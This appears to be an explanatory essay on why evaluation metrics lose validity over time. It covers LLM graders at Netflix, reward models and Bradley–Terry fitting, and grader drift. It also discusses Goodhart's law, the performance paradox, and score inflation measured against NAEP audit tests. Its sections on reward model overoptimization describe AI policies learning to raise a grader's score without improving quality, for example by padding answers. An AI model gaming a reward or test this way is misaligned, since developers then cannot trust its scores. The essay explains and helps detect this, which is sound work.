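# Why learned evaluation metrics lose validity over time and how organizations detect it

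## What does it mean for a metric to lose validity?

Organizations often have to judge things they cannot observe directly, such as the quality of a hospital's care or how much mathematics a school's pupils know. Administrators therefore rely on indicators, which are measurable substitutes such as deaths after surgery or marks on a test. Developers of AI systems face the same problem, and many now use a grader, an automated scorer that reads each output of a system and returns a number or a verdict. Indicators and graders can both stop measuring what people chose them to measure while still producing results.

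*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader of this kind at Netflix. A language model wrote short explanations of why a viewer might like a recommended title, hundreds of thousands of them a week. People could not rate that many, so a second language model passed or rejected each one, and human raters checked a sample of about 300 a week. Suppose the owner of a similar grader let the human checks lapse. The grader agreed closely with the raters last year, but its pass rate has since climbed from 75% to 90%. The explanations may have improved. They may also have shifted toward phrasings that the grader passes and a person would reject, or a supplier may have swapped the model behind the grader for a more lenient one. No one can tell which from the pass rate alone. Many companies ignore this ambiguity in their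 monitoring. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes dashboards that track a grader's average score and alert a team when it falls, on the assumption that the grader's standards stay the same.

### Validity, reliability and discrimination

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Because it depends on the conclusion as well as the score, the American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* treats the phrase "the validity of the test" as a mistake. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, gives the example of a final exam in statistics, which may be good evidence that a student knows basic statistics but poor evidence about the student's mathematics in general. Similarly, the developers of the Netflix grader tested it on examples of which slightly more than half were failures, a far higher share than in normal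 output, because they wanted enough bad cases to learn from. The grader's agreement with humans on that set is evidence about whether it can recognize a bad explanation, but not about how many bad explanations the system produces.

Reliability is a narrower property than validity: it is the consistency of a measurement when someone repeats it. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but inaccurate. Graders can also be consistently wrong, so *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a valid grader. Its verdict should stay the same when an edit, such as a formatting change, doesn't affect the relevant quality, and it should change when a small edit does. A grader that gave every answer the same mark would meet the first condition but fail the second.

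Discrimination here means a metric's ability to separate better performers or outputs from worse ones. An invented example shows how a metric can have one of these properties without another. Three metrics score five performers, which could be hospitals or chatbots, whose true level of performance is known.

| Performer | True performance | Inflated metric | Saturated metric | Scrambled metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
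| A | 50 | 70 | 98 | 60 |
| B | 55 | 75 | 99 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 98 | 70 |
| D | 65 | 85 | 99 | 55 |
| E | 70 | 90 | 99 | 65 |
| Average | 60 | 80 | 98.6 | 60 |

If a second measurement a week later gives the same figures, all three metrics are fully reliable, and each has lost something other than reliability.

The inflated metric has the wrong level, with every score 20 points too high, but the order and the gaps are intact, so a patient or customer looking for the best performer will still pick E. A regulator with a pass mark of 65, however, will pass all five when only D and E deserve it. Score inflation is a rise in scores larger than the rise in the performance they represent. If the scores matched the true figures last year and true performance has not changed, the entire 20-point rise is inflation.

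A metric is saturated when nearly everyone scores so close to the top that it no longer distinguishes between them. The small differences that remain here are useless, since C is better than B but scores a point lower. The scores are also inaccurate in this example, but a metric can be saturated even when its scores are accurate. If all five had become excellent, scores of 98 and 99 would be correct, and the metric would still be no help in choosing between them.

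The scrambled metric is the hardest to catch. Its scores have the same average and spread as true performance, so checking only their distribution would not reveal a problem. But it ranks C first and puts four of the ten possible pairs of performers in the wrong order, compared with an average of five for random guessing.

When a metric's scores are at the wrong level, they can rise without real improvement. When the scores lose their spread or fall in the wrong order, the metric can't be used to tell better from worse. Scholars of public administration use the term "performance paradox" for the weakening over time of the link between indicators and performance. The term can cover either failure, so it helps to check which one the evidence shows in each case.

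### Why the kind of loss matters

The losses differ in whether anyone can undo them. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, write a grader's score for an output as

score = g(w · z + b)

where z is the grader's set of assessments of the output on separate criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight on each criterion, b is a fixed offset, and g converts the total to the reporting scale, with higher totals earning higher scores. If only b changes, all outputs shift together and keep their order. Anyone with a few outputs whose proper scores are known can calculate a correction, just as subtracting 20 repairs the inflated column in the table. If w changes, outputs can trade places, and two that used to share a score may now deserve different ones. No formula applied to the old scores can work out which is which, so somebody has to score the outputs again. If g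 goes flat, different outputs receive the same number and no adjustment of that number can pull them apart. Zhang and Yang therefore prescribe recalibration for the first kind of change, rescoring for a change of order, and withdrawal of the grader when the scale has collapsed. They had the replacement of one model version by another in mind, but the algebra holds whatever the cause. It does have a limit, which they acknowledge: z is invisible, so the data can reveal that the order changed without revealing which criterion gained weight.

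*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation more exactly for AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level anyone has observed. If the scores are close together but well below any ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, from which a benchmark may recover when a better kind of model appears. The paper's index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then computes e^(−R²). The result is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls toward 0 as they separate.

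Whether a benchmark looks saturated enough to retire depends heavily on how one estimates the standard error. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions, for example, the best model might score 95% and the fifth-best 94%. Akhtar and colleagues replace the question count with its square root, here 100, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. The standard error is then about 3.2 percentage points and the saturation index about 0.91, which they class as very high saturation. With all 10,000 questions in the formula, the standard error drops to about 0.3 points and the index to almost zero.

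In practice, a metric tends to lose validity in several ways at once. Koretz imagines an employer who tests applicants' vocabulary with 40 well-chosen words. The employer couldn't distinguish between applicants using words that everybody knows, such as "bath" and "carpet", or words that nobody knows, so the list consists of words that only some applicants know. Then someone teaches each applicant the 40 words on the way in. Most now get inflated scores, and many are bunched at the top. The remaining differences in rank reflect who paid attention to the lesson. The test itself had no flaw, and the applicants really did learn the 40 words, but the employer can no longer use those words to infer how many others an applicant knows.

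### How a learned metric is made

A learned metric uses a scoring rule that its developers fitted to data, often human ratings, whereas a metric such as a hospital's mortality rate uses a formula that someone wrote down. The best-known example in AI is the reward model, which supplies the score that another AI system is trained to raise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method. A language model generates two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. After collecting many such pairs, the developers take a language model, add a small component that turns its internal state into a single number, and train the combined model until the preferred answers tend to get higher numbers.

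The link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores a and b, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

With scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A lead of 3 points gives about 95%, and equal scores give 50%. The developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. To do this, they reduce the average penalty, which for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the model scored the preferred answer one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored that answer one point lower.

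The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% chance that the first answer is preferred as scores of 2 and 1. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and even with a new reward model, a score of 7 on its own doesn't indicate how good an answer is. Each human comparison also covers two answers to the same prompt, so the data can't show whether a poem that scores 7 is better than a piece of code that scores 5.

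A language model can also grade by rubric. Each Netflix grader uses a fixed prompt template that holds one written criterion, the explanation to be graded, and some facts about the titles the explanation mentions. The model returns "pass" or "fail" with a reason. The developers don't change the model's parameters, but the rubric still depends on data, because they had another language model repeatedly revise the rubric's wording in response to cases where the grader and the human raters disagreed. They also counted it as an error when the grader and the raters rejected an explanation for different reasons, because the system passes the grader's reason to the writing model as an instruction for the next draft.

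### The training loop

A grader's scores can be used to report the results of a process or to drive the process itself. In the basic training loop, the system being trained, called the policy, assigns probabilities to possible answers and generates some for a batch of prompts. The grader scores these answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This cycle often repeats for thousands of steps.

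Left alone, this procedure favors anything that raises the score, whatever the reason. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and train the policy to maximize

average score − β × KL divergence

where β sets how heavily the penalty counts. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's output probabilities have moved from those it began with. To compute it, one takes the answers the trained policy now gives, finds for each the natural logarithm of its present probability divided by its original one, and averages. If a policy began by choosing evenly between two answers and now gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.37 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If nothing has changed it is zero. The figure measures distance only, and a policy can travel equally far toward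 better answers or worse ones.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that the reward model is fitted to raters' comparisons of answers from the starting policy, and that training then moves the policy toward different kinds of answers. The further the policy moves, the more the reward model has to score answers unlike those it was fitted to.

To study the consequences, researchers need two scores. The proxy score comes from the grader in use, and the gold score comes from a more trusted standard that the grader is meant to approximate. Ideally, careful human raters would provide the gold score, but they are expensive, so Wolf and colleagues use a much larger reward model instead. Their gold score is therefore a reference point for the experiment and may itself be wrong. Overoptimization is training against the proxy score past the point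 where the gold score stops rising.

### Three sources of change

A metric can lose validity because the people or models it scores adapt to it. Applicants who learn the 40 words do this deliberately. A policy in training does it without intending to, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. Adaptation isn't bad in itself, and it is usually the reason for having a metric. A hospital that cuts its death rate by treating patients better has also adapted. Validity declines when the score responds to something other than the performance it is meant to measure.

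A metric can also lose validity when its environment changes, even if the metric and what it evaluates stay the same. A hospital's patients may become older on average, or a chatbot's users may start asking about subjects its rubric doesn't cover. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the term "judge drift" for cases where a fixed grader's scores match human evaluation less closely because users, company policies or the mix of cases have changed.

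A metric can also lose validity when someone changes the grader. A developer may edit the rubric or refit the reward model, or a supplier may update the underlying model, sometimes without announcing it. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) notes, in discussing automated peer review, that Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026. A cutoff that a conference fits to one version's scores may therefore soon have to be used with another's. Li calls this kind of change in the grader itself "judge drift", but Kleinkop and colleagues use the phrase to mean almost the reverse. "Grader drift" is a general term for any change over time in how well a grader agrees with the human judgment it is meant to reproduce, whatever the cause.

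With learned metrics, the causes also reinforce each other. Many developers collect new human comparisons on the latest policy's answers and refit the reward model to them before training again. The policy's adaptation to one reward model therefore shapes the data used to train the next. Each refit can also shift all the scores, because the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fix a zero point. If the average score was 3 under last month's reward model and is 4 under this month's, the increase isn't evidence of progress until developers score the same answers with both models.

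## Why do indicators stop telling good performers from bad ones?

The management scholars Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta introduced the performance paradox in a 1994 article in *Research in Organizational Behavior*. They observed that firms kept adding performance measures and that the new ones correlated only weakly with the old. They argued that organizations stay in control partly by not knowing exactly what performance is. They attributed the turnover of measures to a process they called running down. According to Meyer's chapter *Finding performance* (2002), almost all measures lose variance as people use them, and with it the ability to distinguish good performance from bad, so managers look for replacements.

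*The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (Van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) applied the idea to government and defined the paradox as a weak correlation between indicators and performance. A weak correlation is harder to check for than a loss of variance, and it can occur even when variance hasn't fallen, as with the scrambled metric in the earlier invented table.

### Four ways of running down

Meyer and Gupta attributed running down to four processes, which they called positive learning, perverse learning, selection and suppression.

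Positive learning is real improvement. As everyone gets better, an indicator that once picked out bad performers picks out fewer of them. For example, *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (Meyer, 2002) charts scrams, or emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors, at the ten best and ten worst plants. If the worst plants caught up by becoming safer, the scram count helped to make them safe but is now little use for ranking plants. Health services sometimes retire medical indicators for this reason.

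Perverse learning, or gaming, means learning to raise the score without improving the performance behind it. Van Thiel and Leeuw take an example from the economist Peter Smith. After the British National Health Service agreed that no patient should spend more than two years on the waiting list for an operation, average recorded waiting times fell. But waiting time was counted only from the first hospital consultation, and hospitals were postponing consultations, so patients waited as long as before.

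This is clearly score inflation. Whether the figures also stopped distinguishing fast hospitals from slow ones depends on whether all hospitals delayed consultations by similar amounts. Suppose two hospitals both take 22 months from a family doctor's referral to the operation, but one holds the consultation after 2 months and the other after 12. Their recorded waits are 20 months and 10, so the second hospital looks twice as fast. If both had delayed the consultation equally, their recorded waits would have been too short but still equal. Van Thiel and Leeuw report only the average, so their evidence doesn't show whether the figures still distinguished fast hospitals from slow ones.

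Organizations can also game an indicator by choosing whom to serve. Governments set up employment agencies to help the people who most need it, but often judge the agencies by how many clients find work. An agency can raise that number by accepting people who would have found jobs anyway. Van Thiel and Leeuw cite Belgian welfare services that skipped "difficult" clients in favor of easy ones.

Selection, in Meyer and Gupta's sense, means replacing performers. Baseball clubs drop weak hitters, so the remaining hitters are more alike. Batting averages are another of Meyer's examples of running down. But players can also become more alike by learning from one another, and a chart of the spread of batting averages can't separate this effect from selection. Meyer concedes that the causes of running down are "often indistinguishable".

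Suppression is the least clear of the four. Meyer defines it as withholding performance data when differences persist, while van Thiel and Leeuw define it as ignoring the differences. Van Thiel and Leeuw promise an example, but they later discuss agencies that work at looking efficient, which is closer to gaming. School league tables fit Meyer's definition better. Bird, Cox and colleagues note in *Performance indicators* (2005), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, that Ireland and New South Wales legislated against tables based on test scores and that Wales and Northern Ireland stopped publishing theirs. Critics had objected that the tables ignored schools' circumstances and had harmful side effects, so there may have been good reasons to withhold the tables. But the differences between schools remained, and parents could no longer see them in a table.

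### The Dutch police

Van Thiel and Leeuw's other main case fits none of the four processes. The percentage of crimes that the Dutch police solved was falling, which suggested that their work was getting worse. Yet over the same period the authorities arrested, prosecuted and punished more offenders. Van Thiel and Leeuw report a 1999 analysis by Wiebrens and Essers, who attributed the discrepancy to changes in the crimes. Crime had become more violent, but the indicator gave serious and minor offenses the same weight. The police were also arresting more groups who had committed crimes such as vandalism together, so the average arrest solved fewer crimes.

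In a hypothetical example, the police solve 200 of 1,000 crimes in one year and arrest one person for each. The next year they solve 180 of 1,000 and arrest three people for every two crimes solved. The share of crimes solved falls from 20% to 18%, while arrests rise from 200 to 270.

The cause was a change in the environment, not gaming. Bird and colleagues warn more generally that when the mix of cases drifts, it becomes unclear whether a change in an indicator means better or worse performance. Wiebrens and Essers concluded that the indicator needed replacing. However, their finding concerns the trend for the police as a whole. A rate that is misleading about that trend might still separate a good local force from a bad one.

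### Losing discrimination without gaming

Positive learning and selection can weaken the correlation between scores and performance even when everyone is honest and the measurement is as accurate as ever. Write each performer's score as

score = T + E

where T is true performance and E is measurement error unrelated to T. If σT and σE are their standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, the correlation between score and true performance is

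r = σT / √(σT² + σE²)

Suppose that the true performance of a group of hospitals has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the error in their scores has a standard deviation of 7.5. The correlation between scores and true performance is then r = 10 / √(100 + 56.25) = 10 / 12.5 = 0.80. If the weaker hospitals catch up until the standard deviation of true performance halves to 5 points, while that of the error stays at 7.5, the correlation falls to 5 / √(25 + 56.25) = 5 / 9.01, or about 0.55. If performance and error both follow a bell curve, the probability that the scores put a random pair of hospitals in the right order falls from about 80% to about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

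Only the ranking of hospitals has become less reliable. Each hospital's score is as accurate as before, so a regulator can still trust it when comparing the hospital with a fixed minimum standard. A patient who picks the wrong hospital also loses less, because the hospitals now differ less.

Gaming can have a different effect on the same figures. If every hospital inflates its score by the same amount, the correlation doesn't change. If the inflation varies between hospitals as much as the measurement error does, and is unrelated to quality or to that error, the correlation falls from 0.80 to about 0.69, but the spread of scores widens from 12.5 points to 14.6. A manager who watches only for bunched scores would miss this kind of gaming, and might mistake real improvement for gaming. Meyer's chapter *The running down of performance measures* starts from the premise that improving a measure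 usually shrinks the differences between scores, whether or not performance improves too. That is plausible for measures with a natural limit, such as zero scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns), where honest and dishonest performers end up with the same score, but less plausible for measures without one.

The calculation also assumes that the error stays constant, which isn't true of every indicator. In a hospital with 400 patients and an underlying death rate of 10%, chance alone gives the recorded rate a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. At an underlying rate of 2%, it is 0.7 points. The error can therefore shrink along with the real differences, and the correlation may not weaken.

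### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The two best-known laws about indicators both concern what happens when people use them for control. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, was originally about monetary policy. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes the British authorities' experience of running a new approach to managing money, adopted in 1971, as troublesome. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *goodharts law*, a recollection by Goodhart reposted in 2018, calls this a humorous, throwaway line, but it rested on a useful comparison. The oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 could have upset any monetary relationship, yet the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the ones the authorities had chosen as targets.

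Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the regularities the law describes are real, not coincidences in the data, but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The popular version, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) quote in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

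The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s from studying social programs. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was the rate at which American police departments solved crimes. A burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. The American figures therefore overstated police performance, whereas the Dutch ones understated it. The practice also damaged criminal justice. Campbell's law covers this kind of harm, but Van Thiel and Leeuw limit the performance paradox to errors in reports about performance.

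David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. Regressional Goodhart arises because a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In the original hospital example, a hospital that scores 25 points above average is probably only about 16 points better than average, because measurement error helps put hospitals at the top. Regressional Goodhart is the easiest variant to deal with, since statisticians can discount high scores for this error.

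Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes performers outside the range in which the indicator correlated with good performance. Cutting the average hospital stay from ten days to seven might reflect better care, but cutting it to one day might mean sending sick people home.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length in a chatbot. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, people deliberately manipulate the proxy, as hospitals did when they delayed consultations.

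El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. Further optimization eventually stops advancing the goal in the weak form of Goodhart's law, and works against it in the strong form. The danger is greater when the distribution has a long tail, so that very large gaps are rare but not negligible. The highest scores may then come mostly from those gaps.

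The laws and variants match some causes of running down much better than others.

| Cause | Goodhart's law | Campbell's law | Closest variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive learning | Partly | No | None |
| Perverse learning | Yes | Yes | Adversarial; causal or extremal if no one means to cheat |
| Selection | Partly | No | Regressional, in part |
| Suppression | No | Partly | None |
| Changed environment, as with the Dutch police | No | No | None |

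Positive learning fits Goodhart's law only if the law's "regularity" means the correlation between scores and performance, which fell from 0.80 to 0.55 in the hospital example. The relationship score = T + E did not change. With selection, regressional Goodhart explains why the people an employer keeps for their high scores are often less good than they look, but not why their scores bunch together. Campbell's law can explain suppression when officials withhold figures because of the pressure attached to them. Goodhart's law is therefore a poor guide to a league table in which every hospital has become good, because it would lead an investigator to look for cheating.

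### How strong is the evidence?

Meyer claims that almost all measures run down, but chose the examples to illustrate this, and they come from a few fields: baseball, health care, nuclear power, commercial banking, mutual funds and ratings of new cars. No one can say how common running down is, or how quickly it happens, without a count of the measures that kept their spread through similar use. Some of the examples may also have other explanations. Money-market fund yields, for instance, could bunch together simply because interest rates are low.

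Van Thiel and Leeuw also rely on selected cases, mostly from other people's research, and they end by asking academics to formulate and test theories of the paradox. They do cite Carol Fitz-Gibbon's survey of 104 heads of British primary schools, which was based on Smith's list of eight unintended consequences of monitoring performance. In answers to open-ended questions, the heads mentioned every consequence except ossification, or organizational paralysis. This is decent evidence that the problems were familiar in schools, but it doesn't measure how much validity any indicator lost. Research on school tests offers firmer evidence, because researchers can compare gains on a test that carries rewards with gains on another test.

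The weak correlations between measures are much better documented than running down, but they may have little to do with it. Meyer reports that profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and operating efficiency are weakly and sometimes negatively correlated across large numbers of firms. This may be because some of the measures have decayed, or because a firm can be profitable without being efficient or well liked, so the measures would never have agreed. *The Myth of Firm Performance* (Miller, Washburn and Glick, 2013) favors the second explanation and recommends that researchers replace the general idea of firm performance with more specific aspects of it.

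A study described by Social Science Space (2013) treated profitability, liquidity, growth and stock market performance as separate dimensions and tested indicators for each on 37,262 annual records from 4,868 listed American organizations. The growth indicators, which were sales, employees and assets, worked less well in unstable years such as 2002 and 2008. The researchers suggested that these respond to a shock at different speeds. Sales can drop at once while assets keep growing because the company is finishing investments already under way. Measures of the same dimension can therefore diverge even when no one is gaming them.

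A low correlation at a single moment is thus poor evidence of decay. Two measures that capture different sides of performance should correlate weakly from the start and stay that way, whereas if one has decayed, the correlation should have been higher before. But a falling correlation doesn't prove gaming or a faulty measure either. Two measures with the same accuracy as the hospital score, and with unrelated errors, would correlate at 0.64 before the hospitals converged and at 0.31 afterwards, even though both still measured the same thing as accurately as before. To diagnose decay, an investigator has to know whether the spread of true performance has changed, which the suspect measure can't show by itself.

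### Would more indicators help?

Van Thiel and Leeuw report that Meyer and Gupta's remedy is to use "multiple, uncorrelated, and varying but comparable performance indicators". Meyer prefers uncorrelated measures because, if two measures always rose and fell together, one of them would be enough. Taken literally, the remedy is hard to carry out, because uncorrelated indicators can't all be good measures of the same thing. If two indicators are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with true performance can't add up to more than 1. Two equally good indicators can therefore correlate with performance at no more than about 0.71 each, and four at no more than 0.50.

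The advice to use unrelated indicators makes more sense if each one measures a different dimension of performance. When several indicators measure the same dimension, their errors should be unrelated, so that a trick that raises one doesn't raise the others. Bird and colleagues recommend choosing a small number of dimensions and, typically, several indicators for each. For organ transplants, their dimensions might include transplant survival, the number of patients treated, how risky those patients were, patient satisfaction, waiting times and deaths on the waiting list. A hospital that improved its survival figures by refusing the sickest patients would then show a less risky group of patients, and perhaps more deaths on its waiting list. It is useful for indicators to be related in this way, because cheating on one tends to show up in another.

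It is also hard to change indicators while keeping them comparable. Van Thiel and Leeuw think a performance paradox is more likely when indicators are few and never change, since people have time to learn them. Bird and colleagues want definitions to stay consistent over time. When an indicator has to change, they ask for either a record of the change and an assessment of its effects, or a new baseline. An organization can meet both demands if it compares hospitals only within the same year. To follow a hospital across the change, it has to run the old and new indicators side by side for a while, and by then people may have learned to game the old one.

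Even well-chosen indicators are hard to use for deciding bonuses. Meyer followed the western region of Global Financial Services (a pseudonym), which tried from 1993 to 1996 to pay people for both financial and non-financial results. The firm first used a formula with fixed weights, but employees learned to game it and earned large bonuses without delivering profits. Management then made bonuses conditional on minimum financial and customer-satisfaction results, which made the scheme very hard to explain. Next it let managers weigh the measures by judgment, which took a great deal of time and left employees unable to understand how their pay was set. After several quarters, financial results increasingly determined the evaluations, which the firm had set out to avoid.

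## How much of a score gain is real when rewards depend on it?

School tests offer some of the best measurements of score inflation, because many American pupils take two tests in the same subject. States use one to judge schools and, in some places, teachers and pupils. The other, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), is a federal survey with few consequences for schools. Pupils who have become better at mathematics, for example, should score higher on both. If scores rise only on the test that carries rewards, the pupils have probably learned something narrower than mathematics.

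NAEP is the audit measure here, a second measurement of the same performance that the people being judged have had little reason or chance to adapt to. For each subject and grade, its organizers typically sample about 1,750 pupils from about 100 schools in a state and give different pupils different questions. They publish results for states and large urban districts but not for individual schools, so a teacher gains little by preparing a class for the test.

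The two tests use different scales, so researchers convert each gain to standard deviations of pupils' scores. Suppose a state's average rises by 0.60 standard deviations on its own test and by 0.20 on NAEP. One third of the gain has carried over to NAEP, and the other 0.40 is an estimate of score inflation. That estimate could be too high if the state test measures real learning that NAEP misses.

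### What the comparisons found

In one of the starkest cases, fourth-grade reading scores on Kentucky's state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average pupil above about 77% of the earlier group. Ronald Hambleton and colleagues reviewed the state's testing program in 1995 and found no gain on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP).

In other studies, part of the gain did carry over. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, cite research in which gains on state tests were two to six times as large as gains on NAEP, including studies of Kentucky (Koretz and Barron, 1998), Texas (Klein and colleagues, 2000) and several states (Jacob, 2007). If NAEP captured all the real learning, between a sixth and a half of these gains were real. In New York, scores on the state's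 eighth-grade mathematics test rose nearly seven times as much in the testing program's first three years as NAEP scores did over a four-year span that included those years. The state's education commissioner and the chancellor of its Board of Regents publicly called the state results misleading and promised less predictable tests.

Ratios like these can be misleading when NAEP scores barely move. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) reports that gains on state tests exceeded NAEP gains by about 0.08 standard deviations every two years in Jacob's data, which covered four states in the 1990s. Ho had found the same average excess across 26 states between 2003 and 2005. With an excess of 0.08, the state gain is twice NAEP's if NAEP rises by 0.08, but six times NAEP's if NAEP rises by only 0.016. The excess is therefore a better guide than the ratio to the amount of inflation.

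Score inflation can also distort comparisons between groups. In Texas and in Jacob's states, low-income, Black and Hispanic pupils gained ground on white pupils on the state test, but the audit test showed no matching improvement. An official who relied on the state scores would have overestimated how much these gaps had narrowed.

### How teaching to a test inflates scores

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) explains score inflation by comparing two sets of weights. The test weight of a skill is how much the score rises when a pupil gets better at that skill. The inference weight is how much the skill matters to the conclusion people draw from the score, such as "these pupils know eighth-grade mathematics". The two rarely match, because a test covers only a sample of the subject. The mismatch does little harm while nobody teaches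 to the sample, because pupils who are good at one part of mathematics tend to be good at the rest.

Reallocation means moving teaching time toward topics that carry a lot of weight on the test. Suppose algebra, geometry and statistics matter equally, but the test gives 60% of its marks to algebra, 40% to geometry and none to statistics. A school moves lessons from statistics to algebra, and its pupils' mastery of algebra rises by 10 points while their mastery of statistics falls by 10. The test score rises by 6 points, but average mastery of the three topics doesn't change. This isn't purely perverse learning in Meyer and Gupta's sense, because the pupils do know more algebra, but it is a mistake to treat the score as a measure of mathematics as a whole.

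Even a well-made test, with at least one question on every standard in the state's curriculum, can leave skills untested because one standard can include several. For example, a standard might require pupils to rotate, transform and resize shapes, while the test only ever includes questions about rotations. Teachers who notice this can skip the rest of the standard.

Coaching means teaching details of the test that don't matter to the conclusion drawn from the scores. Pupils can't easily work out square roots by hand, so people who write questions on the Pythagorean theorem tend to choose triangles whose sides are whole numbers. A 2002 test-preparation book for Massachusetts told pupils to use the "popular Pythagorean ratios" of 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who has memorized these can see sides of 5 and 12 and answer 13 without knowing the theorem. Coaching therefore makes even the marks on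 a single topic misleading, whereas the algebra marks are still good evidence about algebra after reallocation.

Some teachers change the scores. In New York, schools used to grade their own pupils' Regents Examinations, the state's high school exit exams. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2016) estimates that teachers inflated about 40% of scores near the proficiency cutoffs.

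Cutoffs also affect teaching, because when officials judge a school by how many pupils pass, the school has a reason to focus on those just below the pass mark, whom researchers call "bubble students". Several studies found that these pupils made more progress than others on high-stakes tests under such systems, but Jennings and Sohn found no similar advantage on a low-stakes test.

### Could something else explain the gap?

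Pupils may not try hard on NAEP because it doesn't count. Their scores would then be too low, but the gain would be unaffected if they tried equally little every year. Koretz and Béguin therefore consider motivation a smaller problem for comparing trends than for comparing levels. It would still matter if effort on NAEP declined over time. A false gap between the gains on the two tests could also appear if more low-scoring pupils started being excused from one test than from the other.

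The tests differ in content and format too. After the No Child Left Behind Act required every state to test pupils and judge schools by the results, NAEP's governing board asked a panel how to use NAEP to check state results. The panel concluded that any amount of growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because differences in features such as format and difficulty could limit how closely the tests agree. Koretz and Béguin reply that this confuses the test with what people want to learn from it. Hardly anyone wants pupils to be able to do algebra only in multiple-choice form, so a gain that disappears when the format changes is evidence of inflation.

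Their reply is strong on test format but weaker on test content. A state may have good reasons to teach some topics earlier than NAEP tests them, and its pupils may make real progress that NAEP mostly doesn't measure. Whether the resulting score gains count as inflation depends on whether the state presents its scores as a measure of its own curriculum or of mathematics in general.

Derek Briggs and others have estimated fairly small effects of coaching on mathematics scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, which might suggest that inflation is usually modest. Koretz and colleagues answer that SAT coaching differs from test preparation in schools, and that the SAT studies are weaker. Those studies have to adjust statistically for differences between coached and uncoached pupils, whereas most studies of school tests compare the same pupils, or randomly equivalent groups, on both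 tests.

In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Richard Phelps accepts that scores inflate but attributes this to lax test security, whatever the stakes, and argues that the studies blaming high stakes left out important variables. Security matters, since a teacher who has seen the questions can teach the answers. But tighter security can't stop a teacher from learning from published past papers that 3:4:5 triangles are common.

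The two explanations also predict different results. If teachers have seen this year's paper, their pupils should do well on both its familiar and its unusual questions, but if teachers have prepared pupils from past papers, the pupils should do worse on the unusual ones.

### Audit items inside the test

Koretz and Béguin proposed looking for that difference with a self-monitoring assessment, an ordinary state test that includes some audit items. These are questions on the same subject that avoid the patterns teachers have come to expect. An audit item on the Pythagorean theorem might allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number. Others might cover topics that the test usually leaves out. Pupils answer the audit items in the same sitting as the other questions, so they have the same reason to try. Hidden test cases can play a similar role for AI graders.

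The calculation starts from a simple model of the two scores:

score on familiar questions = K + I + D

score on audit items = K

Here K is what the pupil knows, I is inflation, and D is any difference in difficulty that would exist without inflation. Apart from chance error, the gap between the scores is therefore I + D.

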